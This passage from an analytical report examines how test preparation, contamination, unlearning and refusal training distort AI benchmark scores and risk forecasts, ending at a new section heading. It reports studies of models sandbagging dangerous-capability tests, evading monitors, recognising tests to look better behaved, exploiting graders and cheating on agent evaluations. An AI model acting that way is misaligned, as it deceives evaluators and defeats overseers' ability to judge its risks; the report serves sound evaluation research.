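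The same audit found faults that lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Many of the hidden tests rejected correct fixes because they required a particular function name or checked for features that the task description did not mention. A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score about 84 per cent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so this ceiling may partly explain the slow progress OpenAI had noticed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test independently, now labels it flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

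OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with human supervision flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers flagged 249.

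The best model's score of 80.3 per cent means it solved about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the lower count of broken ones, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, but the supervised review found this fault in only about 30 tasks. In the rest, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it. Some faults raise such a score and others lower it, so even the direction of its error is uncertain.

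### Practice environments

Developers increasingly build simulated computer systems for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program checks the results. If a public benchmark has this structure, a developer can copy its layout and type of task without copying any of its questions.

Careful developers check their training tasks for copies of benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The benchmarks include three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Such a check can rule out most copying, but it cannot measure how much of an improvement depends on habits that suit Terminal-Bench and are of little use elsewhere, because tasks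 can require the same habits without overlapping.

A model trained this way gains some real skill, but part of what it learns may only be how to satisfy the checking program. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its own tests of AI agents and found several cases in which models cheated by getting hold of solutions, and several in which they exploited the way the test was graded. If a developer's practice tasks reward such tricks, training on them will raise a model's scores on any benchmark that has the same weakness.

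Practice may have greatly improved the real capability of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, both use the same base model, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and to practice in artificial environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, slightly above the leading American models. Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to withhold its weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

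News reports disagree about how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically on tasks that involved finding security flaws. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it had no dedicated security training and that the ability appeared as Z.ai gave it longer and more varied programming tasks. If KrASIA is right, the programming training also improved the model's security skills, which is strong evidence of a general improvement. If Axios is right, the CyberGym score could come more from practice on similar tasks. That practice could still have made the model better at finding flaws in real programs, but a test that resembles the practice is poor evidence of this.

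### Fresh twins and later questions

To measure how much of a score comes from knowing the test, an evaluator can write a twin, a new set of questions made in the same way as the old one. The drop from the old test to the twin has several parts:

old score − twin score = gain from having seen the old questions + effect of harder questions + chance

Suppose Alder's model scores 70 on Breach-100 and 58 on a twin. A model whose training ended before Breach-100 came out scores 50 and 45. It cannot have trained on either set of questions, so its five-point drop suggests that the twin is a little harder. Exposure to Breach-100 would then explain the other seven points of Alder's 12-point drop. This calculation assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same amount, which may not be true if the models differ in ability.

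The best-known example of a test rebuilt to match the original is the new version of ImageNet, and its results are mostly evidence against the idea that public tests become useless. Models scored lower on the new version, but newer models lost less than older ones and the order stayed the same. A buyer would have chosen the same model using either set of scores, even though the old scores overstated how well it would do on new pictures.

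Language-model rankings may be less robust than ImageNet rankings. ImageNet came with a shared training set, so competitors had the same material to prepare with. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that language-model developers choose their own training data, and their preparation for a given test can differ greatly. In the worked model, variation in effort k disturbs a ranking, and every score can fall even when that variation is small. The ImageNet result is therefore good evidence that repeated use of a test does not by itself ruin the order of models, but weaker evidence about tests for which some developers prepare much more than others.

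A twin also fails to detect much of the score gain from training on the test task. Alder's practice programs have the same layout and types of flaw as Breach-100, and so will a faithful twin. Alder's model will therefore do well on both tests, and the small drop in score between them will look reassuring. The change of format in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues revealed more than a twin of MMLU would have, because new multiple-choice questions would still have rewarded practice with multiple choice.

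Evaluators can instead compare a model's results on questions from before its training ended with its results on later ones, which it cannot have seen. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite two studies in which models often did better on datasets that were already public when the models were trained. But later questions can differ in other ways. On Chatbot Arena, the share of requests in Russian rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024, so a model with poor Russian would have done worse over time even if it had never seen any of the requests. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues showed that such a shift can also distort the ranking if the site stops testing one model halfway through.

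Building a test from material newer than a model's training data protects the test only until newer models are trained. ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can write attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, uses 41 security flaws from after 2023. That cutoff was a useful safeguard for testing models trained in 2023, but developers of models released in 2026 could have collected reports on many of those flaws for training.

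New versions of a test are often deliberately harder, which makes the drop in scores between versions a poor measure of exposure. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0. The drop could reflect heavy preparation for the older version, much harder tasks in the newer one, or both.

How organisers choose new questions can mimic the effect of gaming. Wohnig and colleagues describe how the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five models at a disadvantage to equally able models that were not used in the selection. Someone comparing the five models' scores on old and new tests could wrongly conclude that their earlier results were inflated.

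### Public scores beside held-out ones

CAISI can compare public tests with a held-out test, PortBench, whose questions are kept from developers. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check how much of the new version works. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives results on PortBench and SWE-bench Verified for five models. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro adds two more, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. The table shows the scores of all seven models in per cent.

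| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 90 | 80 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 87 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 81 | 78 |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 73 | 41 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming. On the public test, it comes within four points of the older Opus 4.6, but on the held-out test it is 18 points behind. Heavy preparation for public tests may explain the difference, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pair of scores. Either OpenAI prepared that model for SWE-bench to a similar degree, or rewriting a whole program is much harder than fixing one fault for models at this level. The two tests use different tasks, so the size of the gap cannot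 show which explanation is correct.

Comparing models from the same developer avoids some of this difficulty. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the public score rose by eight points while the held-out score hardly changed. Anthropic may have improved the newer model in ways that suit SWE-bench, deliberately or not. However, the standard error on Opus 4.8's PortBench score is four points, and the score for Opus 4.6 is presumably about as uncertain, so the comparison could have missed a real gain of several points.

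The models also rank differently on the two tests. Opus 4.8 is six points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the public test and 17 points behind it on the held-out one, and both differences are larger than chance would usually produce. A company choosing a model for programming would choose differently depending on the test. The reversal could reflect exposure to SWE-bench, but GPT-5.5 may also be better at translating programs and Opus 4.8 better at repairing them.

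CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates selective reporting. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it could not have picked them to make the model look bad.

The tests that DeepSeek had left out included CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's set of hacking puzzles. CAISI estimated from part of this set that DeepSeek's model would solve 32 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for Opus 4.6. The puzzles are public, so secrecy cannot explain the difference. On public tests of science and mathematics, the two models were about equal. DeepSeek may have reported only its best results, or concentrated on abilities that happen to be commonly tested. In either case, an evaluator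 who relied on the company's own list of tests would have overestimated the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Public tests and more realistic ones can also rank models in the same order. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, and that the leading American models did much better than both. The order was the same when the models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to between 28 and 29. But the gaps between these models were so wide that a moderate amount of test preparation would be unlikely to change the order.

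### Which way the forecast errs

When preparation raises a score more than it raises capability, an unrevised forecast rule predicts too much harm, and a rule with a threshold raises more false alarms. Preparation also makes danger seem to approach faster than it does. MMLU scores rose over time for a given amount of computing power, but most of the rise disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues equalised the models' preparation. An evaluator who had extended the original trend would have overestimated how fast capability was improving.

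Correcting for these false alarms can cause a more serious error. After the first round of Breach-100, the refitted rule subtracts ten points from every score. Suppose a new developer has never prepared for the test and its model scores 65, which corresponds to 6.5 break-ins a year at the original rate. The refitted rule forecasts 5.5, below the threshold of six, so a dangerous model goes without safeguards. The average correction is right for developers who prepare as much as Alder, but it underestimates the risk from models whose developers prepare less.

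A low score from an unprepared model can also be misleading. Some of the older models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did no better than guessing until they had some training on the task, which took very little computing power compared with pretraining. If a developer releases the weights of such a model, users can do this training themselves, and a forecast based on the original score will then be too low.

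## Training that lowers scores on tests of dangerous capabilities

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can lead to extra safeguards, a later release or more regulation, so a developer may have reason to train its model to score lower. The forecast based on that score may then be too low, depending on how the developer trains the model.

### Four reasons for a low score

Suppose again that Birch has a model that would score 70 on Breach-100 and lead to seven break-ins a year, and that Birch wants it to score 50 instead, to stay below the threshold. Birch could remove the model's skill at breaking into programs, or never teach it. It could remove only what the model knows about the types of flaw in Breach-100. It could train the model to refuse requests to attack software, which leaves the skill in place. Or it could train the model to fail on purpose when a program looks like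 the test. A model might also fail on purpose without any instruction from Birch.

The score is 50 and the forecast is five break-ins in every case. The table gives invented figures for what happens next.

| Reason for the score of 50 | Break-ins if people can use the model only through Birch | Break-ins if anyone can download it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birch removed the skill | 5 | 5 |
| Birch removed only what the test covers | 6 | 6 |
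| The model refuses | 5, while the refusals hold | 7 |
| The model fails on purpose | 7 | 7 |

The forecast is reliable only in the first row, and even there someone who downloads the model might teach it the skill again. Refusals can make the forecast right for a model that Birch controls. But if Birch skips other safeguards because of the low score, the refusals are the only protection left.

### A test that became a training target

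The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a widely used public test of hazardous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented it as a way to measure such knowledge and to compare methods for removing it from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Experts wrote the four-option multiple-choice questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The test has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning. Because the test is public, the questions cover topics that lead up to or resemble dangerous knowledge and leave out the most dangerous knowledge.

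Li, Pan and colleagues took a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, as companies did with other biology tests. That inference is sound when nobody has trained the model against the test, but the benchmark's second purpose is to encourage such training.

Their own unlearning method changes how a model processes hazardous text and is designed to leave its processing of ordinary text unchanged. It reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25. The cybersecurity score fell from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent, but the MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. The researchers did not train on the test questions, but for biology they used the scientific papers from which the experts had written the questions. This is close to training on the test task, except that the aim is to lower the score.

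To check that the effect went beyond the published questions, they also tested models on 122 biology questions they had considered too sensitive to release. Models did about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The method also reduced scores on introductory virology and computer security, so its effect was, if anything, too broad. But the private questions were written through the same process and in the same format as the public ones. Like a twin of Breach-100, they could not show whether the model had lost the knowledge or only the ability to use it in this kind of test.

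In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning left most of the hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B. The unlearned model scored 29.9 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, but they raised its score to about 62 per cent, close to the original 64.4, without teaching it the subject again. They also trained a copy of the original model to refuse hazardous questions. This copy scored 27.9 per cent, even though the scoring used the option the model rated most likely and ignored any written refusal. A WMDP score therefore can't distinguish unlearning from refusal training, and neither method had erased the knowledge.

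Researchers still aim for a score near 25 per cent. *SAUL* (2026) tunes every method it compares until the average biology and cybersecurity score is about that low, then compares how much general knowledge is left. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) treats a lower score as stronger forgetting. Aiming for a low score is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it makes the score a poor measure of what a model still knows. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowers Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.10 to 26.47 per cent by redirecting the model's internal activity while it answers. The weights do not change, so they must still contain whatever knowledge produced the first score. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) similarly concludes from other work that people can often recover unlearned knowledge and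 that much of it may remain in the weights.

Hidden knowledge matters less if a developer keeps the weights private and users can only send questions, the main case Li, Pan and colleagues had in mind. For a model that anyone can download, the score before unlearning is the safer basis for a forecast.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer can instead filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which amounted to between 8 and 9 per cent of all documents. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which judged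 their content. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The knowledge was far harder to restore in the filtered models than in unlearned ones. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. This is good evidence that filtering removed the knowledge instead of hiding it.

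The work also exposed a weakness in WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent. A model could therefore lose many points by forgetting this trick while still knowing as much biology as before. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

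The filtered models' scores may still be an incomplete measure of risk. A language model compiled the filter's list of terms from the papers behind WMDP's biology questions, so the filter targeted the test's topics and may have missed other dangerous biology. The filtered models could also use hazardous information when someone supplied it. They did well on 1,000 questions that each included a scientific abstract containing the answer. A low score without outside information may therefore understate what a model with a search tool can do, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a user could do the same search without the model. None of the defences they tested, including combinations of filtering and later safeguards, withstood further training combined with supplied information.

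The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that reasons much better could work out the missing facts from the biology that remains.

### Scores with the safeguards off

Safeguards can change a score substantially. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters. When a filter detects a cybersecurity task, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyberattack tests, while Mythos 5 does far better. As long as the filters work, Fable 5's score is a fair basis for forecasting what the public can do with it, but Mythos 5's score is the better guide to what could happen if someone stole the weights or got past the filters.

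Some tests require more than turning off filters, because the model itself has learned to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores on some of its automated biology tests, so it ran those tests on a "helpful-only" version, which it had trained to stop refusing. It used the same version for expert testing and a trial of how much the model helps people plan a biological catastrophe.

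Even a helpful-only score is a lower limit on what a model can do, because better instructions or further training may raise it. On a test of completing a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded with the usual instructions, but it succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time after an automated search for better ones. Training on successful examples helped less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had also warned Anthropic that scores on another test, of how well models can control their written reasoning, depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. With AISI's wording, Mythos 5's score rose substantially.

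An evaluator who wants to know the worst a model could do should therefore use the highest score from several serious attempts. A forecast based on that score is less likely to miss a danger, but it will be too high for a model whose safeguards work, so the evaluator has to estimate separately how often those safeguards fail. The helpful-only version can also differ from the released one in unintended ways. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version sometimes still considered refusing.

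### Underperforming on purpose

Training can make a model underperform on dangerous-capability tests without anyone intending it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes how a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability with shallow unlearning may only teach the model to hide it. If a developer trains a model to stop refusing but penalises only open refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead. The paper also mentions that bad actors might train a model to defeat these tests. In each case, people may release the model with fewer safeguards than it needs.

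Experiments leave little doubt that models can selectively underperform. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises earlier work in which leading models did worse on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance. A model that scores well on ordinary tests may therefore still be underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites a study in which some models underperformed strategically as part of wider, unprompted deceptive behaviour.

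Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect from the answers alone. Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking a memory problem sometimes use a multiple-choice test. Someone guessing on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and the chance of getting ten or fewer is below one in a thousand. A patient who does that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this method on small language models told to underperform, but the models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. A model that does this can score near chance, just like one that doesn't know the answers.

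Another approach uses a series of results to distinguish strategic underperformance from real inability. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) models an agent that faces repeated evaluations and a safety threshold, and derives statistical tests for making this distinction. The statistical tests rely on assumptions about how the agent behaves, which an evaluator would have to justify for a real model.

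Developers also check a model's written reasoning for signs of underperformance. Anthropic had another of its models grade 2,440 records of dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate errors and lack of effort. A researcher then read the nine records with the most worrying grades. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to try properly. In two others, it decided not to try its hardest on a dangerous part of a biology task. The last was a programming task in which the model chose not to use an unfair shortcut. Anthropic concluded that the final model showed no concerning underperformance, and that the helpful-only model's hesitation added some uncertainty but probably had little effect on the results.

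This kind of check depends on the model revealing its intentions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, could do so undetected, even by monitors designed to catch it. This does not show that the model underperforms without being told to, but it makes records with no sign of deliberate underperformance less reassuring for models of similar ability.

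### Models that recognise a test

Publication can also affect scores slowly, without any developer preparing for the test. Researchers describe a test in papers and blog posts, developers collect these pages for pretraining, and later models may recognise the test. A model can then behave differently during the test than it would with real users, even if the questions were not in its training data.

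In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 wrote that the task's format came from published studies and that the required answer layout suggested an automated test. It then worked on the task, giving the fact that it was a test as one reason for helping. Recognizing the test may have raised the score, because the same model might have been more hesitant with a real user.

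*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 conversations from tests from 333 from real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Among the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from each company did best.

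Those figures are for models asked directly, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. But there is evidence that models make the distinction without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied could be used to distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

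Developers also count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The rates vary widely with the model and the test:

| Model | Setting | Share of runs that mention a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tests for scheming | Up to a third |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, same level of reasoning effort | 41.1% |
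| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated use by OpenAI's staff | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated use by OpenAI's staff | 9.6% |

The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training, according to Anthropic figures cited by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues. Anthropic also reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its earlier models.

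A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of mentions is not necessarily reassuring. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less than its predecessor but could often tell tests from real use anyway. Different measures of test recognition also disagree. For Mythos 5, Anthropic found only weak correlations between internal signals and the model's own ratings of how artificial a conversation seemed.

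It is less certain that publication causes the recognition. Many tests look artificial, and a model could notice this without having read about them. Reinforcement learning is another possible cause, since it rewards a model for satisfying whatever program or person grades its work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being graded after training meant only to improve its capabilities. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 became more aware of graders as training went on. Keeping descriptions of tests out of the training data might therefore reduce recognition but not end it.

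### What recognition does to results

Anthropic examined whether recognising a test changes Mythos 5's behaviour. It chose 200 of its behavioural tests in which the model often mentioned being tested, and repeated them while suppressing three internal signals associated with that recognition. Suppressing one of the signals clearly reduced such mentions and increased misbehaviour, including accepting authorisation the model could not verify and bypassing steps that required approval. Suppressing the other two had smaller and less consistent effects, similar to those of suppressing unrelated signals. Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons remained rare in every version.

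Recognition therefore seems to make some models look modestly better behaved than they are. The signals may also carry other information, such as how friendly the model is, so recognition may not explain all of the change.

OpenAI checked for a similar effect in its simulation of everyday use. GPT-6 Astra took 53 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Tests that the models said they recognised therefore don't explain the improvement, although tests they recognised without saying so still could. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence either way, because the model mentioned being tested so often and the testing period was short. OpenAI suggests that evaluators can treat tests in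 which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated ones.

These results mostly concern how models behave, and there is much less evidence that recognition lowers scores on tests of what they can do. Forecasters cannot assume that it always does, because in one documented case it raised a score. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, as an example of a model exploiting its knowledge that a task is a test. Anthropic later found three more solutions reached in unintended ways and corrected the model's best single-agent score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent.

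### What developers have done, as far as anyone can tell

Developers openly train models to refuse harmful requests, so low scores from refusal are common, and careful evaluators can correct for this by testing a helpful-only version. There is some evidence that developers also limit the dangerous abilities themselves. Several have said that they filter harmful material from pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the commentator thezvi wrote that the model was weaker at cyberattack and biological threats partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. If so, a low score for that model reflects a real lack of ability, and a forecast based on it could be right. Outsiders would need the training records to confirm this.

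The evidence for the other two responses comes almost entirely from experiments. Academic researchers openly tune models to get low WMDP scores, but they do this to compare methods. None of the studies above documents a company doing it to stay below a threshold, or training a model to fail on purpose.

Some recent decisions also suggest that leading developers do not routinely push their scores down. OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattack, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons. Both companies accepted the extra safeguards that followed, but they could still release their models in some form. A developer facing a ban, or one that cannot afford strong safeguards, would have more reason to lower its scores.

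The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Training records are private, and an outsider who sees a low score usually cannot tell which of the four reasons explains it. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 also shows that a developer may not need to change a score. The company judged that the model had not crossed its higher threshold, for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. When the evidence is that close, the result depends on the developer's judgement, and the same incentive that could lead a developer to lower a score could also influence how it interprets the score.

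## Competition between developers and equal preparation before testing

In the worked model, a developer decided how much to prepare for a test without considering other developers. On a leaderboard, the value of a few extra points depends on how close the next model is and how much its developer has prepared. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this competition and a testing protocol that could end it. Their results are about rankings and apply only indirectly to forecasts of harm.

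### Rewards for rank

The game begins when a benchmark designer commits to a way of testing. The developers see it and then all choose, at the same time, how much test-specific effort to make. Each has a model with a capability θ (no longer the forecast rule, as in earlier sections), which the developers know and the designer does not. A model's score is v(θ, e), where e is the total amount of preparation it has had for the test. The developer of the model in place j receives a reward R_j, which never increases further down the ranking, and pays a cost c(e) for its effort. Each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. The developer therefore chooses e to maximise

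R(rank) − c(e)

Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about scores. With equal preparation, the more capable model scores higher. More preparation never lowers a score, but it helps less and less until the score levels off. Finally, the extra preparation a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises. If the weaker model needs 100 more training steps than the stronger one to reach 60 per cent, it also needs at least 100 more than the stronger one to reach 70 per cent.

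### Why an equilibrium would have no test preparation

Chen and colleagues prove that if the developers' efforts ever reach a Nash equilibrium, where no developer can gain by changing only its own effort, the ranking matches the order of capability and no developer prepares for the test.

In equilibrium, the ranking must be right. Suppose a weaker model scored higher than a stronger one. The weaker model's developer must have found it worth the cost to raise its score from the stronger model's level to its own. The stronger model's developer could make the same improvement with no more extra effort, and at no greater cost, because it starts from a lower level of effort. It would also gain at least as much from overtaking as the weaker model's developer would lose by falling back. It would therefore want to overtake too, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

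The argument for zero effort starts at the bottom of the ranking. The weakest model comes last in any equilibrium, so its developer saves money by not preparing. The next weakest model then stays ahead of it without preparation, so its developer also stops, and the same reasoning applies all the way to the top. (This assumes that ties do not favour the weaker model.)

Zero effort is therefore the only candidate for an equilibrium, and it fails if any developer can profitably overtake the model just above. If e_r is the effort that the model in place r needs to do this, there is no equilibrium when

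c(e_r) < R_(r−1) − R_r

for any place r. The left side is the cost of overtaking and the right side is what one place is worth.

### A race that starts again

Suppose two models would score 60 and 58 on Breach-100 without preparation. Each extra point costs $1 million, first place is worth $10 million more than second, and the stronger model wins ties. If neither developer prepares, the weaker model's developer can spend $3 million to score 61 and take the lead. The other developer then spends $1 million to draw level and win the tie. This continues until both models score 67. The weaker model's developer would then have to spend a total of $10 million to reach 68, which would cancel the gain from first place, so it stops preparing. Its rival no longer has to prepare either, so both models return to their original scores, and $3 million is again enough to take the lead.

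The example has developers take turns to make it easier to follow, but the theorem shows only that no fixed pair of efforts would last. It does not rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their efforts at random, and this example has one if they can buy fractions of a point. In that equilibrium, each developer spends nothing one time in five. Otherwise, the stronger model's developer spends a random amount up to $8 million, and the weaker model's developer spends a random amount between $2 million and $10 million. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the weaker model comes first 48 per cent of the time.

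In the race with turns, preparation adds from zero to nine points to the weaker model's score, so a forecaster's correction based on one version of the model may be wrong for the next version. With random efforts, preparation adds 4.8 points on average. Subtracting that average would still leave a typical error of about three points, which is larger than the real difference between the models.

Races are most likely on tests where scores are close together. Chen and colleagues mention MMLU, on which the leading models have similar high scores, and Humanity's Last Exam, on which early models had similar low ones. Races also depend on how rewards are distributed. If only first place is rewarded, developers race for first, but if the first ten places are rewarded equally, the race is between tenth and eleventh. Developers have less reason to overtake one another when rewards decline gradually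 with rank.

### How closely real contests fit the theory

Chen and colleagues assume that developers know each other's capabilities and that even the smallest lead decides the reward. *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) instead assumes that contestants know only their own ability and that results depend partly on luck. Under these assumptions, a little more effort improves the chance of winning only slightly, and an equilibrium exists.

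Qiu and colleagues assume that contestants divide their time between creative work, which improves a model generally, and mechanistic work, such as trying thousands of settings, which only improves its fit to the contest. They define benchmark hacking as doing more mechanistic and less creative work than the same person would do without competition. In equilibrium, only contestants below a certain ability do this. A test could therefore have a lasting error that is larger for weaker models, which the theory of Chen and colleagues does not allow.

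The two papers also differ on prizes. In one model, a large gap between first and second place can start an endless race, while in the other, concentrating prizes at the top leads the most able contestants to do more creative work. Qiu and colleagues find support for their prediction in 26 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. But they could not observe the two kinds of work directly, so they treated a steady rise in a contestant's scores as a sign of creativity, though patiently adjusting settings might produce the same pattern.

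A less encouraging result of their model is that if AI tools make mechanistic work productive enough, contestants of every ability do only that kind of work, and results no longer show who is more able.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* instead models developers whose reward depends on the share of head-to-head comparisons they win. A small improvement therefore brings a small reward, and an equilibrium exists if the returns to investment diminish quickly enough. The paper also examines records from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) up to September 2026. Developers improved most in categories where they were furthest behind. For every ten points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained 4.8 more points there. From July 2024, the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53 per cent, and that between the first and fiftieth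 by 66 per cent.

Smaller gaps make overtaking easier, which should encourage the race that Chen and colleagues describe. However, the same paper finds that customers of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, have spread their use over more developers. One place in the ranking may therefore be worth less than if the top developer won every customer. The paper does not establish that leaderboards caused any of these changes. Developers could also have caught up by adopting each other's published methods, which would have improved their models whether or not anyone ranked them.

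A developer can sometimes overtake a competitor without any training. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58 per cent of the time, so luck in the voting can easily change the order. They also prove that developers can benefit from entering copies of the same model, which Singh and colleagues did in their experiment.

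Hays and colleagues propose that developers also rank their own entries. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, every model involved gets the lowest of their scores. If Singh and colleagues had ranked the unlucky copy first, both copies would have scored 1052. Ranking the lucky copy first would have kept its score at 1069, but nobody could have known beforehand which copy that would be, so the extra entry would not have improved their chances. This remedy addresses a kind of luck that equal training would not remove, because identical copies remain identical after the same training.

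### What equal preparation does to the race

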